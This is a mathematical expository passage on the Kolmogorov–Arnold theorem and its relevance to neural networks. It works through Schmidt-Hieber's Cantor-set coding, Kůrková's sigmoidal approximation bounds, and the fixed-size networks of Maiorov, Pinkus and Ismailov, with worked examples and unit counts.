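For $n$ inputs, $\psi$ puts $n-1$ zeros between neighbouring digits. Some numbers have two decimal expansions, such as $0.5=0.4999\dots$, so we have to choose one. The resulting formula is exact, has one term instead of $2n+1$, and holds for every $f$, continuous or not. Ismailov's theorem for arbitrary functions needed Zorn's lemma because its inner functions were continuous, but here we can read $g$ off the digits.

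With a single term, continuous inner functions cannot give every point of the square a different code. Let $z$ be a continuous function on the square. Two opposite corners either have the same value of $z$, and so share a code, or have different values. In the second case, two separate routes along the edges connect the corners, and $z$ takes every value in between on both routes, so two different points again share a code. Any function of $z$ then has the same value at both points. Schmidt-Hieber accordingly describes continuity as the main technical obstacle in proving the theorem.

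Without continuity the representation is nearly trivial, and the difficulty moves to the outer function. Take the target $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$:

| Code | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Value of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4998 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.4999 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5000 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.5001 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The neighbouring codes 0.4999 and 0.5000 represent points near the top and at the bottom of the square, respectively. With more digits, the codes on either side of 0.5 get arbitrarily close together while the drop approaches 1, so the outer function $g$ is discontinuous there. Although the target is linear, $g$ has infinitely many jumps, one at every code whose last nonzero digit belongs to $x_1$. At 0.123, for example, it drops from 0.3 to 0.2.

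Interleaving also gives distant codes to neighbouring points. The point $(0.4999, 0.3)$ has the code 0.43909090, while $(0.5, 0.3)$ has the code 0.53. This makes the inner function jump, but it doesn't make the outer function $g$ rough, because $g$ can take similar values at both codes. The outer function becomes rough only where distant points have neighbouring codes.

### Spreading the codes over the Cantor set

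Schmidt-Hieber's repair leaves gaps between the codes. To compute a code, we write the inputs in binary, interleave the bits, double each bit and read the result in base three. For example, 0.70 begins 0.101 in binary and 0.40 begins 0.011. Interleaving these bits gives 100111, so the code for $(0.70, 0.40)$ begins 0.200222 in base three, which is about 0.702.

All codes use only the digits 0 and 2. The numbers between 0 and 1 that we can write this way form the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval if we remove its open middle third, then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on without end. In formulas, with $a_1,a_2,\dots$ as the bits of $x$, the representation is

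$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=g\Big(3\sum_{p=1}^{n}3^{-p}\varphi(x_p)\Big),\qquad \varphi(x)=\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{2a_j}{3^{\,1+n(j-1)}}.$$

The gaps keep distant points apart. If two codes first differ at digit $J$, that digit makes a difference of $2\cdot3^{-J}$, and the later digits can cancel at most $3^{-J}$ of it, so the codes are at least $3^{-J}$ apart. For the target $x_2$, the outer function still has to fall from 1 to 0 where $x_1$ crosses ½. But the codes on the two sides are now ⅓ and ⅔, with no code between them, so the fall is no longer a jump.

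The same argument shows how smooth $g$ is. If two codes are less than $3^{-kn}$ apart, their first $kn$ digits agree. The first $k$ bits of every input then agree as well, so the inputs differ by at most $2^{-k}$. In other words, bringing the codes $3^n$ times closer together halves the largest possible distance between the inputs. If $f$ is Hölder continuous with exponent $\beta$ and constant $Q$, it follows that

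$$|g(s)-g(t)|\le 2^{\beta}Q\,|s-t|^{\beta\log 2/(n\log 3)}$$

for all $s$ and $t$ in the Cantor set.

For a Lipschitz function with $Q=1$, the exponent is about 0.315 with two inputs and 0.063 with ten. Two codes a millionth apart can have values of $g$ that differ by up to 0.026 with two inputs and 0.84 with ten, so the outer function can be very steep even though it is continuous.

The outer function's argument must also be extremely precise. For ten inputs of ten bits each, the code has 100 digits in base three, or about 48 decimal digits. Freedman (2024), in *What can ML learn from the proof of the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem?*, agrees with critics that the theorem demands unrealistic precision, and looks to its proof instead of its statement for relevance to machine learning.

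The drawback of this repair is that its inner function is discontinuous. With two inputs, $\varphi$ jumps from 0.083 to 0.667 at $x=½$, and it has smaller jumps at ¼, ¾ and every other fraction whose denominator is a power of two. By the standard of the first objection, this is worse than Kolmogorov's inner functions, which are continuous.

The map from codes back to points is continuous but not invertible on the whole Cantor set, although Schmidt-Hieber describes it as an invertible space-filling curve, meaning one that passes through every point of the cube. With two inputs, the codes 1/12 and 2/3 both decode to $(½, 0)$, since ½ is both 0.1000… and 0.0111… in binary. The map is one-to-one only on the codes that $\varphi$ produces, which is enough for the formula.

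The function $f$ can jump even when the outer function $g$ is smooth. If $g(t)=t$, then $f$ is the code itself. The points $(0.49, 0.3)$ and $(0.51, 0.3)$ are close together, but their codes differ in the first digit, so their values of $f$ differ by at least ⅓. Schmidt-Hieber also shows that any function that is constant on each of the $2^{kn}$ cells of a binary grid has a Lipschitz outer function, however much it jumps from cell to cell. This is a drawback for learning in Poggio and Girosi's sense, which favours smooth functions that fit the examples. Choosing the smoothest $g$ that fits the examples would not favour smooth $f$.

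### Why the approximation rate stays the same

To turn the exact formula into an approximation, we keep only the first $K$ bits of each input. This divides the cube into $2^{Kn}$ cells of side $2^{-K}$, each with its own code. Rounding changes each input by less than $2^{-K}$, so the error is at most $Q\,2^{-\beta K}$. (Schmidt-Hieber's bound is twice as large.) With $m=2^K$, we store $m^n$ values and get an error of order $m^{-\beta}$, which is the benchmark for Hölder functions.

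It may seem surprising that nothing is lost, since $g$ has a much smaller Hölder exponent than $f$. The reason is that the Cantor set is also much smaller than the interval. To cover the whole interval with pieces of length $3^{-Kn}$ we need $3^{Kn}$ of them, but $2^{Kn}$ are enough for the Cantor set. Schmidt-Hieber expresses this through its dimension, $\log 2/\log 3\approx0.63$. The ratio of smoothness to dimension, which determines the rate, is the same for $f$ and $g$:

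$$\frac{\beta\log 2/(n\log 3)}{\log 2/\log 3}=\frac{\beta}{n}.$$

The formula replaces a function of several variables with a function of one variable, but the curse of dimensionality is as bad as before. For a Lipschitz function with $Q=1$, seven bits per input bring the error below 0.008, which takes $2^{14}=16{,}384$ values for two inputs and $2^{70}$, or about $10^{21}$, for ten.

The rates no longer match for functions smoother than Lipschitz. If $f$ has two continuous derivatives, fitting a linear function in each of the $m^n$ cells reduces the error to order $m^{-2}$. This extra smoothness does not carry over to the outer function $g$. The codes 0 and $2\cdot3^{-kn}$ stand for the points $(0,\dots,0)$ and $(0,\dots,0,2^{-k})$, so for the linear target $f(x)=x_n$, $g$ changes by $2^{-k}$ over a distance of $2\cdot3^{-kn}$. Since this holds for every $k$, the exponent of $g$ cannot exceed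 $\log 2/(n\log 3)$, the value for $\beta=1$.

Ignoring constants, an error of 0.0001 in two variables requires 100 cells per axis ($10^4$ in total) at the better rate and 10,000 per axis ($10^8$ in total) at the worse one. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether the construction extends to smoother functions, but reports that Lu, Shen, Yang and Zhang reached the optimal rate for such functions by adding local Taylor expansions to a similar network.

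### A ReLU network that reads digits

We can turn the truncated formula into a ReLU network whose first layers compute the bits of each input. The first bit is 1 if $x\ge½$ and 0 otherwise. Doubling $x$ and subtracting this bit leaves a remainder whose first bit is the second bit of $x$, so we can repeat the step. For 0.70, the first bit is 1 and the remainder is 0.4. The next bit is 0 with remainder 0.8, and the third is 1.

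The comparison with ½ is a step function, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly. Schmidt-Hieber replaces it with a steep ramp, the difference of two ReLU units. Each bit takes two hidden layers with four units per input, which compute the ramp and carry forward the remainder and the part of the code found so far. After $2K$ such layers, three more hidden layers finish the calculation. With two inputs and $K=3$, the network has $2K+3=9$ hidden layers:

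| Hidden layer | Units | What the units compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 8 in each | three bits of each input |
| 7 | 2 | the inner values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
| 8 | 1 | the code |
| 9 | 65 | the outer function |

The ninth layer has $2^{Kn}+1=65$ units because there are 64 cells, eight along each axis, and one more point at the end of the interval. Its units bend the output at the cells' codes, so their weighted sum joins the stored values with straight lines. For the input $(0.70, 0.40)$, the first eight layers produce the code 0.702, and the ninth returns the value of $f$ at $(0.625, 0.375)$, the lower left corner of the cell. If $f$ is the product $x_1x_2$, the output is 0.234 and the correct value is 0.28.

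This answers the part of the objection about fixed units, because every hidden unit is a ReLU and only the 65 weights leaving the last hidden layer need to depend on $f$. Schmidt-Hieber adds that small changes in $f$ cause only small changes in these weights. Other authors instead removed the dependence on $f$ with specially designed activation functions. The claim about bits still holds, because the 65 weights contain one value of $f$ for every cell.

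However, the ramps cause errors. For a Lipschitz function with error measured as a plain average, Schmidt-Hieber's recipe makes the first ramp 1/64 wide when $n=2$ and $K=3$. If $x_1$ lies within 1/128 of ½, its first bit comes out as a fraction. The code then usually falls between valid codes, and the output can be far from $f$. Across all three bits of both inputs, this can happen on about 9% of the square. Steeper ramps shrink the affected region but cannot remove it, because the staircase jumps and a ReLU network is continuous.

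For this reason Schmidt-Hieber's theorem bounds an average error, not the largest one. The average is at most

$$2\,(Q+\|f\|_\infty)\,2^{-\beta K}.$$

With $Q=\|f\|_\infty=1$ and $\beta=1$, this bound is 0.5 for $K=3$, which is too large to be useful. It falls below 0.01 at $K=9, where the wide layer has 262,145 units for two inputs. The gaps in Kolmogorov's staircases cause the same problem, which he handles with $2n+1$ shifted systems. Schmidt-Hieber's formula has only one system, so no other terms can make up for a bad value.

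Schmidt-Hieber compares the digit-reading layers to the early layers of a pre-trained network, which are trained on one classification problem and reused for the next, where only a new output layer is learned. But pre-trained layers are useful because they were trained on related data, whereas the digit-reading layers are the same for every problem and involve no training. Schmidt-Hieber also notes that on real data the early layers do depend on the problem, and that updating all the weights works better.

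Schmidt-Hieber also drew a closer comparison, with decision trees, which split the input space into cells and predict one value in each. Tree methods choose their splits to suit the data, while this network always uses the same grid. Changing the weights of the early layers would produce other partitions. Schmidt-Hieber suggested using the construction as a starting point for training and left the comparison with standard starting points to future work.

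### Is the theorem about deep networks?

Schmidt-Hieber concludes that it is more natural to read the theorem as describing a deep network than one with two hidden layers, because most of the layers are needed to approximate the inner function. Eight of the nine hidden layers in the network above approximate it, and 22 of 23 would with $K=10$.

But the construction is only one possible network. It proves that this many layers are enough to reach the benchmark rate but doesn't prove that fewer would fail. Most of the parameters are also in the wide layer once $K$ is more than a few bits. For two inputs and fully connected layers, the counts of weights and biases are as follows.

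| Bits per input, $K$ | Hidden layers | Parameters before the wide layer | Parameters in and after the wide layer | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 405 | 196 | 33% |
| 5 | 13 | 693 | 3,076 | 82% |
| 10 | 23 | 1,413 | 3,145,732 | 99.96% |

The digit-reading layers are such a small part of the network that replacing them with a single hidden layer barely changes its size. The truncated inner function is a staircase with $2^K$ steps, so one hidden layer can compute it with two ReLU units for each of the $2^K-1$ jumps. For $K=10$ and two inputs, this takes 4,092 units, compared with 160 in the 20 digit-reading layers. A single unit then holds the code, and the wide layer follows as before. The new network has three hidden layers instead of 23 and about 0.5% more parameters.

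Three hidden layers therefore reach the same rate, so small depth cannot explain the inefficiency of Kůrková's earlier network, which needs more than $m^{n+4}$ weights by Schmidt-Hieber's count.

Depth does save many units in the inner function. Schmidt-Hieber points out that deep networks extract bits much more efficiently than shallow ones. Reading 20 bits of one input takes 160 units in a deep network and about two million in a shallow one. With two inputs, however, the outer function needs about $10^{12}$ units in either case. The saving would matter only for targets whose outer function needs far fewer units than a full table of values.

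The conclusion also concerns a modified formula. Schmidt-Hieber's version keeps the split into inner and outer functions, but it no longer requires the inner function to be continuous and keeps only one of the $2n+1$ terms. The network also only approximates the target function. Shen, Yang and Zhang designed a very similar network without reference to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. Its first layers find the number of the cell that contains the input, and its last layers look up a value for that cell. Gaps in the numbering serve the same purpose as the gaps in the Cantor set.

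In 2020, Montanelli and Yang stayed closer to the original theorem by building deep ReLU networks from a version with a continuous inner function. The error of their networks depends on the smoothness of the outer function. Schmidt-Hieber notes that this makes it hard to derive an explicit rate from the smoothness of $f$, because the outer function depends on $f$ in a complicated way.

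## Kůrková's reply: approximate instead of representing exactly

In *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, Kůrková agreed that both objections hold for Kolmogorov's exact formula, but she rejected the conclusion drawn from them, because a network only has to approximate its target. Cybenko had likewise written in 1989 that demanding an exact representation "is asking for too much".

Kůrková points out that most of the famous rough functions are limits of smooth functions, including Weierstrass's continuous function that has no slope at any point. If Kolmogorov's functions are likewise limits of functions that ordinary units can compute, we can approximate them with those functions and keep an ordinary network. For the approximations, she uses sums of sigmoidal units with one input, $\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(b_ix+c_i)$, which she calls staircase-like functions.

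### Replacing the functions in the finished formula

The quickest method is to replace the functions in the exact formula one at a time. Suppose there are two variables and we allow an error of 0.1. We first replace each of the five outer functions with a sum of sigmoidal units that differs from it by less than 0.01, which adds less than 0.05 to the error in total. Each outer function is continuous, so there is a distance $\delta$ such that moving its input by less than $\delta$ changes its value by less than 0.01. We then replace each inner function with a sum of units that differs from it by less than $\delta/2$. Each outer function's input is the sum of two inner functions, so it moves by less than $\delta$, which adds less than another 0.05 to the error. The result is a network with two hidden layers of ordinary units.

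In her 1992 paper Kůrková proves an approximation theorem in this way and notes that Funahashi had used the same argument for continuous, increasing activation functions. Hers covers every sigmoidal $\sigma$ with values between 0 and 1, even if it jumps. (Her proof relies on the continuity of the replacements for the outer functions, which fails if $\sigma$ jumps. Relying on the continuity of the outer functions themselves, as above, avoids the problem.)

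This argument gives no estimate of the number of units, because the distance $\delta$ depends on how quickly the outer functions change, and we have no bound on that. The 1991 paper also states an exact version of the theorem in which every one-variable function is a limit of staircase-like functions. This adds little to Kolmogorov's theorem, because every continuous function on a closed interval is such a limit.

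To count the units required, Kůrková used Kolmogorov's construction but stopped it at a finite stage. At any such stage, the construction prescribes values on only finitely many intervals, so she only needed a way to produce steps from sigmoidal units.

### Steps from sigmoidal units

Her lemma on steps is as follows.

*Let $[x_1,y_1],\dots,[x_k,y_k]$ be disjoint intervals, ordered from left to right, and let $g_1,\dots,g_k$ be any numbers. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a sum of $k$ sigmoidal units that is within $\varepsilon$ of $g_j$ on the $j$-th interval, for every $j$, and whose absolute value is nowhere more than $\max_j|g_j|+\varepsilon$.*

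To prove this, we give each interval one unit, which switches on in the gap just before it. We set $g_0=0$ and choose a point $y_0$ to the left of $x_1$ so that the first interval also has a gap before it. For any small $\eta$ there is a number $z$ such that $\sigma(t)<\eta$ for $t\le-z$ and $\sigma(t)>1-\eta$ for $t\ge z$. We choose the weight and bias of unit $i$ so that $b_ix+c_i$ runs from $-z$ to $z$ as $x$ crosses the gap from $y_{i-1}$ to $x_i$. Its output weight is the change in height, $a_i=g_i-g_{i-1}$.

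On the $j$-th interval, units 1 to $j$ are on and the later ones are off. If "on" meant exactly 1 and "off" exactly 0, the sum would be

$$(g_1-g_0)+(g_2-g_1)+\dots+(g_j-g_{j-1})=g_j.$$

Each unit is off by at most $\eta$. If $M$ is the largest $|g_j|$, no change in height exceeds $2M$, so the total error is at most $2kM\eta$. Choosing $\eta=\varepsilon/(4kM)$ makes this bound $\varepsilon/2$.

Inside gap $i$, only unit $i$ is partway between off and on, with output $s$ between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore close to $g_{i-1}+s\,(g_i-g_{i-1})$, which lies between the two neighbouring heights. So the function overshoots by at most $\varepsilon$, which completes the proof.

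The earlier staircase with heights 0, ½ and 1 on $[0,0.2]$, $[0.3,0.7]$ and $[0.8,1]$ takes only two units, because the first step has height 0. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ we can use

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(92(x-0.25)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(92(x-0.75)\big).$$

At $x=0.2$ the first unit receives $-4.6$ and outputs about 0.01, so the sum is 0.005 instead of 0. The error is no larger anywhere else on the three steps. If the gaps were 0.01 wide instead of 0.1, the weights would have to be 920, but two units would still be enough.

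### The network and its size

The 1992 proof uses the lemma once for each hidden layer. Like Kolmogorov's proof, it has several systems of boxes with shifted gaps, but Kůrková lets the number of systems, $m$, grow. In each system, every axis has a staircase of $m+1$ steps, with heights $0,1/m,2/m,\dots,1$ and gaps of width $1/m^2$ between them. By the lemma, $m+1$ units can produce one staircase. Each of the $n$ inputs has a staircase in each of the $m$ systems, so the first hidden layer has $nm(m+1)$ units.

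These steps are only nearly flat, but if the staircases are accurate enough, different boxes still have disjoint intervals of hidden sums, even across systems. The boxes at the origin are an exception, but they all need the same value. The $m$ systems have $m(m+1)^n$ boxes in total. Applying the lemma again gives an outer function with one unit per box. On each box's interval, this function is close to $1/(m-n)$ times the value of $f$ in that box. The formula applies the function to each of the $m$ hidden sums, so the second hidden layer has $m^2(m+1)^n$ units.

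A single round is enough here, since a large $m$ makes the unreliable terms small. To state the exact condition, let $\omega_f(\delta)$ be the most that $f$ can change when every input moves by less than $\delta$. For functions scaled so that $\|f\|_\infty=1$, the theorem is:

*Let $m\ge2n+1$, and suppose that some $v>0$ satisfies*

$$\frac{n}{m-n}+v<\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \omega_f\Big(\frac1m\Big)<v\,\frac{m-n}{2m-3n}.$$

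*Then a network with $nm(m+1)$ sigmoidal units in the first hidden layer and $m^2(m+1)^n$ in the second approximates $f$ to within $\varepsilon$. Except for the weights from the second hidden layer to the output, all its weights and biases also work for every function $g$ with $\|g\|_\infty\le\|f\|_\infty$ and $\omega_g\le\omega_f$.*

The first condition limits the contribution of the unreliable terms, and the second limits how much $f$ varies within a box.

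### What this does to the two objections

The shared weights are her answer to the second objection. Once we have fixed the number of variables, the accuracy and a limit on how fast the targets may change, we can build both hidden layers before seeing any target. If $s_k(x)$ is the output of the $k$-th unit in the second hidden layer, the network computes

$$F(x)=\sum_k d_k\,s_k(x),$$

and only the numbers $d_k$ depend on $f$. Given examples $(x_i,y_i)$, we can choose them to minimize the sum of the squared errors $(y_i-F(x_i))^2$. This is linear regression. The sum of squares is a quadratic function of the $d_k$, so its minimum comes from solving a system of linear equations, and there are no worse local minima to get stuck in. Training the hidden layers as well offers no such guarantee.

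Every unit now has the same activation function, and finitely many numbers describe the target. That is what Poggio and Girosi meant by fixed units and modifiable parameters. In their own networks, the output weights also come from a linear fit when the centres of the hidden units are fixed.

The reply to the first objection is simpler. If $\sigma$ is smooth, so is every function in the network, because each is a finite sum of smooth functions. Vitushkin's theorem does not rule out such approximations, because it applies only to exact representations.

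However, a smooth function can be steep. Each staircase climbs by $1/m$ across a gap of width $1/m^2$, so its average slope there is $m$. The outer function has to move between unrelated values of $f$ over the short distances between intervals. Sharper transitions need larger weights, and the theorem gives a sufficient number of units but no limit on the size of their weights. Small errors in the inputs remain harmless because the whole network stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, but small errors in the hidden sums can move a point from one box's interval to another's, as in the exact formula.

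### An example with an error of 0.1

Suppose that $f$ has two inputs and values between −1 and 1, that it changes by no more than the larger of the changes in its inputs, and that we allow an error of 0.1. The conditions become

$$\frac{2}{m-2}+v<0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1m<v\,\frac{m-2}{2m-6}.$$

With $m=40$, the first condition requires $v$ to be below 0.0474 and the second requires it to be above 0.0487, so no $v$ works. With $m=41$, any $v$ between 0.0475 and 0.0487 works. The same calculation for three inputs gives $m=52$.

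| | Two inputs | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Systems $m$ | 41 | 52 |
| Units in the first hidden layer | 3,444 | 8,268 |
| Units in the second hidden layer | 2,965,284 | 402,563,408 |
| Cells in a grid with the same error | 25 | 125 |

The last row is for a plain lookup table that stores the value of $f$ at the centre of each cell of side 0.2.

A sign error in the proof puts the factor $2m-3n$ in the printed conditions where it should be $2m-n$. With the correct factor, the smallest permitted values of $m$ would be 42 and 53. But the conditions are stricter than the construction requires. The reliable terms are off by at most about $1/m$ in total and the unreliable ones by at most about $n/(m-n)$. These bounds add up to 0.076 for $m=41$ and 0.080 for $m=52$, so the values in the table are sufficient. For two inputs, even $m=32$ would be.

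### Why the network is so large

The construction uses the values of $f$ at only 1,764 points, those of a 42 × 42 grid, and has 41 × 41 = 1,681 units in the second hidden layer for each value. It has this many because each of the 41 systems has its own box for every grid point, and the network contains 41 copies of the outer function, each with steps for the boxes of all 41 systems. But each copy receives the hidden sum of only one system and needs only that system's steps. Giving each system its own outer function would shrink the second hidden layer to 41 × 1,764 = 72,324 units with the same error bound. With $m=32$ it would have 34,848 units, still over a thousand times the number of cells in the grid.

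The comparison with a grid is a little unfair, because a lookup table's values can jump from cell to cell. If $\sigma$ is a step function, which the theorem allows, a network can reproduce the table with 8 units in the first hidden layer, one for each line between cells, and 25 in the second, one for each cell. A cell's unit switches on when the point is on the correct side of all the lines around it. With a continuous $\sigma$, this network fails near the points where four cells meet. If the units for both lines are halfway between 0 and 1 there, none of the four cells' units switches on, and the output is close to 0 whatever the value of $f$. The 41 systems handle such places safely but require many more units.

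Schmidt-Hieber called the construction suboptimal because it uses more than $m^{n+4}$ weights, far above the benchmark of about $m^n$. In the example with two inputs, $m^n$ is 1,681, and connecting every unit in the first hidden layer to every unit in the second takes about 10.2 billion weights. Most of these are zero, since each unit in the second layer uses only the 84 first-layer units of its own system. Excluding the zero weights leaves about 249 million, so the criticism still applies.

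Kůrková was not surprised that the upper estimates for general continuous functions are very large, and thought better ones might be possible for special types of function. Some growth is unavoidable for functions constrained only by a limit on their rate of change, because of the curse of dimensionality. But the factor of more than 100,000 between the network and the 25-cell grid comes from the construction.

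The size also weakens the claim about learning. An example lies in at most one box of each system, so with 1,000 examples, at least 764 of the 1,764 boxes in every system contain none. By comparison, each cell in the 25-cell grid would contain 40 examples on average. Regression has to determine nearly three million weights from 1,000 equations, so infinitely many choices fit equally well. The theorem gives no way to choose among them, which is the problem that Poggio and Girosi's regularization addresses.

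### Do the two sides contradict each other?

The titles of the 1989 and 1991 papers contradict each other, but the mathematics does not. Poggio and Girosi's objections, in a section of their memo headed "An Exact Representation is Hopeless", concern exact representation. In the same section, they write that Vitushkin's results leave the existence of multilayer approximations "completely open", and they cite proofs that such approximations exist with two hidden layers of sigmoidal units and even with one. Kůrková agreed with all of this. She cited the results for one hidden layer herself, including those of Cybenko, Funahashi and Hornik, and said that they make the second hidden layer unnecessary for approximating general continuous functions.

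The remaining disagreement is about the word "relevant". Girosi and Poggio were right that Kolmogorov's formula is not a good representation for a network that learns. Kůrková asked instead whether Kolmogorov's method of proof is useful for understanding networks, and it is, at least to some extent. The memo already cited one piece of evidence for this, Funahashi's paper, which uses Sprecher's version of the theorem in its proof for two hidden layers.

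Kůrková argued that her method was direct. The proofs for one hidden layer were elegant, she wrote, but they relied on advanced theorems of functional analysis and gave little insight into how to construct the approximating network. Her proof describes every unit, so one can count the units and see which properties of $f$ affect their number. In the 1992 theorem, those properties are the largest absolute value of $f$ and its rate of change. Braun and Griebel later judged that she had "partly eliminated these difficulties", which is fair. Her name also appears in Kůrková–Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a 2025 design that *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) cites.

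Kůrková's reply makes its strongest case for multilayer networks on existence, by replacing Kolmogorov's special functions with ordinary units. However, other work had already shown by 1991 that networks of ordinary units can approximate continuous functions. The reply also gives an explicit bound on network size, which was a real advance, but the bound is 403 million units for three inputs and an error of 0.1, too many to justify using such a network. On training, it shows that the last layer is easy to fit once the other layers have been built by hand.

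Kůrková's upper bound for a particular network with two hidden layers gives no reason to prefer two hidden layers to one, because it does not show that a network with one hidden layer needs more units. Kůrková left open whether it does. Poggio and Girosi were more sceptical and saw "no obvious sense in additional layers" within a single network. They allowed that extra layers might help with functions that are compositions of simpler ones, but saw no reason to believe that such functions form a large and interesting class.

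## Networks with a fixed number of units and the precision they need

Kůrková left open whether two hidden layers need fewer units than one. Maiorov and Pinkus (1999), in *Lower bounds for approximation by MLP neural networks*, used the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to show that for some activation functions they do, and by an unlimited margin. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) restates their result, which comes to this:

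*There is an analytic, strictly increasing, sigmoidal function $\sigma$ such that, for every continuous $f$ on the unit cube and every $\varepsilon>0$, some choice of weights and biases gives*

$$\Big|f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{6n+3}d_i\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{3n}c_{ij}\,\sigma(w_{ij}\cdot x+\theta_{ij})+\gamma_i\Big)\Big|<\varepsilon$$

*at every point $x$ of the cube.*

Here $w_{ij}\cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The number of terms depends on $n$ but not on $\varepsilon$, so reducing the error from 0.1 to a millionth changes only the weights and biases. Kolmogorov's formula also has a fixed number of units, but it needs a new outer function for every target, whereas this theorem uses the same activation function for all targets.

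With two or more inputs, one hidden layer of fixed size cannot do this, whatever the activation function. This is the strongest conclusion about layers drawn from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, because it shows that two hidden layers can do something that one cannot.

### Why one hidden layer is not enough

Guliyev and Ismailov (2021), in *Approximation capability of two hidden layer feedforward neural networks with fixed weights*, trace the negative half to a 1993 result by Lin and Pinkus on ridge functions. For example, a single unit whose output depends only on $x_1+x_2$ is constant along the line $x_1+x_2=1$. The product $x_1x_2$ runs from 0 to ¼ on that line, so the unit's output differs from the product by at least ⅛ somewhere. No other choice of weights brings the maximum error below ⅛.

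For $N$ units and two inputs, we can reuse the argument that ruled out an exact formula for $e^{x_1x_2}$, with differences instead of derivatives. Each unit is constant along one direction. For each of the $2^N$ subsets of these directions, we start at a point $x$ and shift by a small multiple of every direction in the subset. We then add the function's values at the resulting points, with a plus sign for an even number of shifts and a minus sign for an odd number. The total is zero for the network, but for $e^{x_1x_2}$ it is nonzero for some starting point and shift, whatever the directions are.

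The possible directions form a closed and bounded set, so the largest such total is always at least some $\delta>0$ that depends only on $N$. The errors at the $2^N$ points must then add up to at least $\delta$, so one of them is at least $\delta/2^N$. With more than two inputs, we set all but two of them to 0 and repeat the argument.

The proof does not depend on the activation function, so it still works if every unit has a different one. Units whose weights point in the same direction together form one ridge function, so the proof restricts the number of directions rather than the number of units. Ismailov therefore states the theorem for networks with any number of units but at most $k$ different weight directions.

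With one input there is only one direction, so the limit does not apply. A single unit is then enough if we choose the activation function well.

### An activation function that contains every polynomial

Ismailov's construction is the easiest to follow. There are countably many polynomials with rational coefficients, so we can list them as $p_1,p_2,p_3,\dots$, and they come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on $[0,1]$. We define $\sigma$ to be a copy of $p_1$ on the interval $[1,2]$, a copy of $p_2$ on $[3,4]$, a copy of $p_3$ on $[5,6]$, and so on. In the gaps we join the pieces smoothly. Then

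$$\sigma(t+2m-1)=p_m(t)\qquad\text{for } 0\le t\le1.$$

To approximate a function $h$ on $[0,1]$, we choose a polynomial $p_m$ close enough to $h$ and use one unit with weight 1 and bias $2m-1$, which shifts the input to the interval where $\sigma$ stores $p_m$.

This $\sigma$ is infinitely differentiable but not sigmoidal, since the stored polynomials can take values of any size. Guliyev and Ismailov (2016), in *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron*, rescale each polynomial to fit in a narrow band just below 1, so that $\sigma$ tends to 1 as its input grows. The output weight and an added constant then reverse the rescaling. The new $\sigma$ is not quite increasing, but it stays within a chosen distance $\lambda$ of an increasing function.

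They also give an explicit list. It starts from a known sequence that contains every positive rational number once, and uses continued fractions to turn each of these numbers into the coefficients of a polynomial. On this list $t^2$ is number 15, which puts it on the interval $[29,30]$. With their settings ($\lambda=1/2$ and intervals of length 1), the activation function there is

$$\sigma(t+29)\approx0.9248+0.0376\,t^2,$$

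so the network $26.6\,\sigma(t+29)-24.6$ computes $t^2$, apart from rounding. In a further paper, *On the approximation by single hidden layer feedforward neural networks* (2017), the weights are fixed in advance and the network has two units.

### From one input to several

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem extends this to several inputs. Ismailov starts from the version with a single outer function $\Phi$ and inner functions of the form $\lambda_q\,\varphi_p(x_q)$. One shift $\zeta$ selects a stored polynomial close to $\Phi$, and shifts $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{2n+1}$ select polynomials close to the inner functions. The result is

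$$f(x)\approx\sum_{p=1}^{2n+1}\sigma\Big(\sum_{q=1}^{n}\lambda_q\,\sigma(x_q-\theta_p)-\zeta\Big).$$

This is the replacement argument that Funahashi and Kůrková used, except that each one-variable function now takes one unit instead of an unknown number.

The $\lambda_q$ are the same for every target, so two inputs leave six numbers to adjust, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_5$ and $\zeta$. The five $\theta_p$ only have to reproduce the fixed inner functions accurately enough, so $\zeta$ alone encodes everything that distinguishes one target from another.

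Maiorov and Pinkus proved only that a suitable activation function exists. The layers can be smaller if the function need not be analytic or strictly monotonic, and *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) gives a version with a smooth sigmoidal function. Guliyev and Ismailov then made such a function computable and published code for it. Their first-layer weights are fixed so that each unit receives a single input, and all the output weights are equal except the one for a unit that supplies a constant.

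### How many units these networks have

These papers present their networks as small. Guliyev and Ismailov count $n$ units in the first hidden layer and $2n+2$ in the second, for a total of $3n+2$. Ismailov gives totals of $9n+3$ for Maiorov and Pinkus's network and $3n+1$ for the formula above.

But the formulas contain more units than that. In Ismailov's formula, the first-layer unit $\sigma(x_q-\theta_p)$ has two indices, because each of the $2n+1$ second-layer units receives its own $n$ values, computed with its own threshold $\theta_p$. An ordinary network needs $n(2n+1)$ first-layer units to produce these values, since all its second-layer units receive the outputs of the same first layer. With only $n$ first-layer units, every second-layer unit would receive the same $n$ numbers.

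| Result | Advertised total | Units in the formula, at most | Two inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorov and Pinkus | $9n+3$ | $18n^2+15n+3$ | 105 instead of 21 | 1,953 instead of 93 |
| Guliyev and Ismailov | $3n+2$ | $2n^2+3n+2$ | 16 instead of 8 | 232 instead of 32 |
| Ismailov | $3n+1$ | $2n^2+3n+1$ | 15 instead of 7 | 231 instead of 31 |

Other counts for the same architecture support the larger numbers. Ismayilova and Ismailov give Kolmogorov's network $n(2n+1)$ units in its first hidden layer, and Ismailov gives the same count at the start of the note with the $3n+1$ claim. *Elementary superexpressive activations* also finds that the number of units in networks built this way grows in proportion to $n^2$. The correction doesn't change the main result, since the number of units still doesn't depend on the accuracy.

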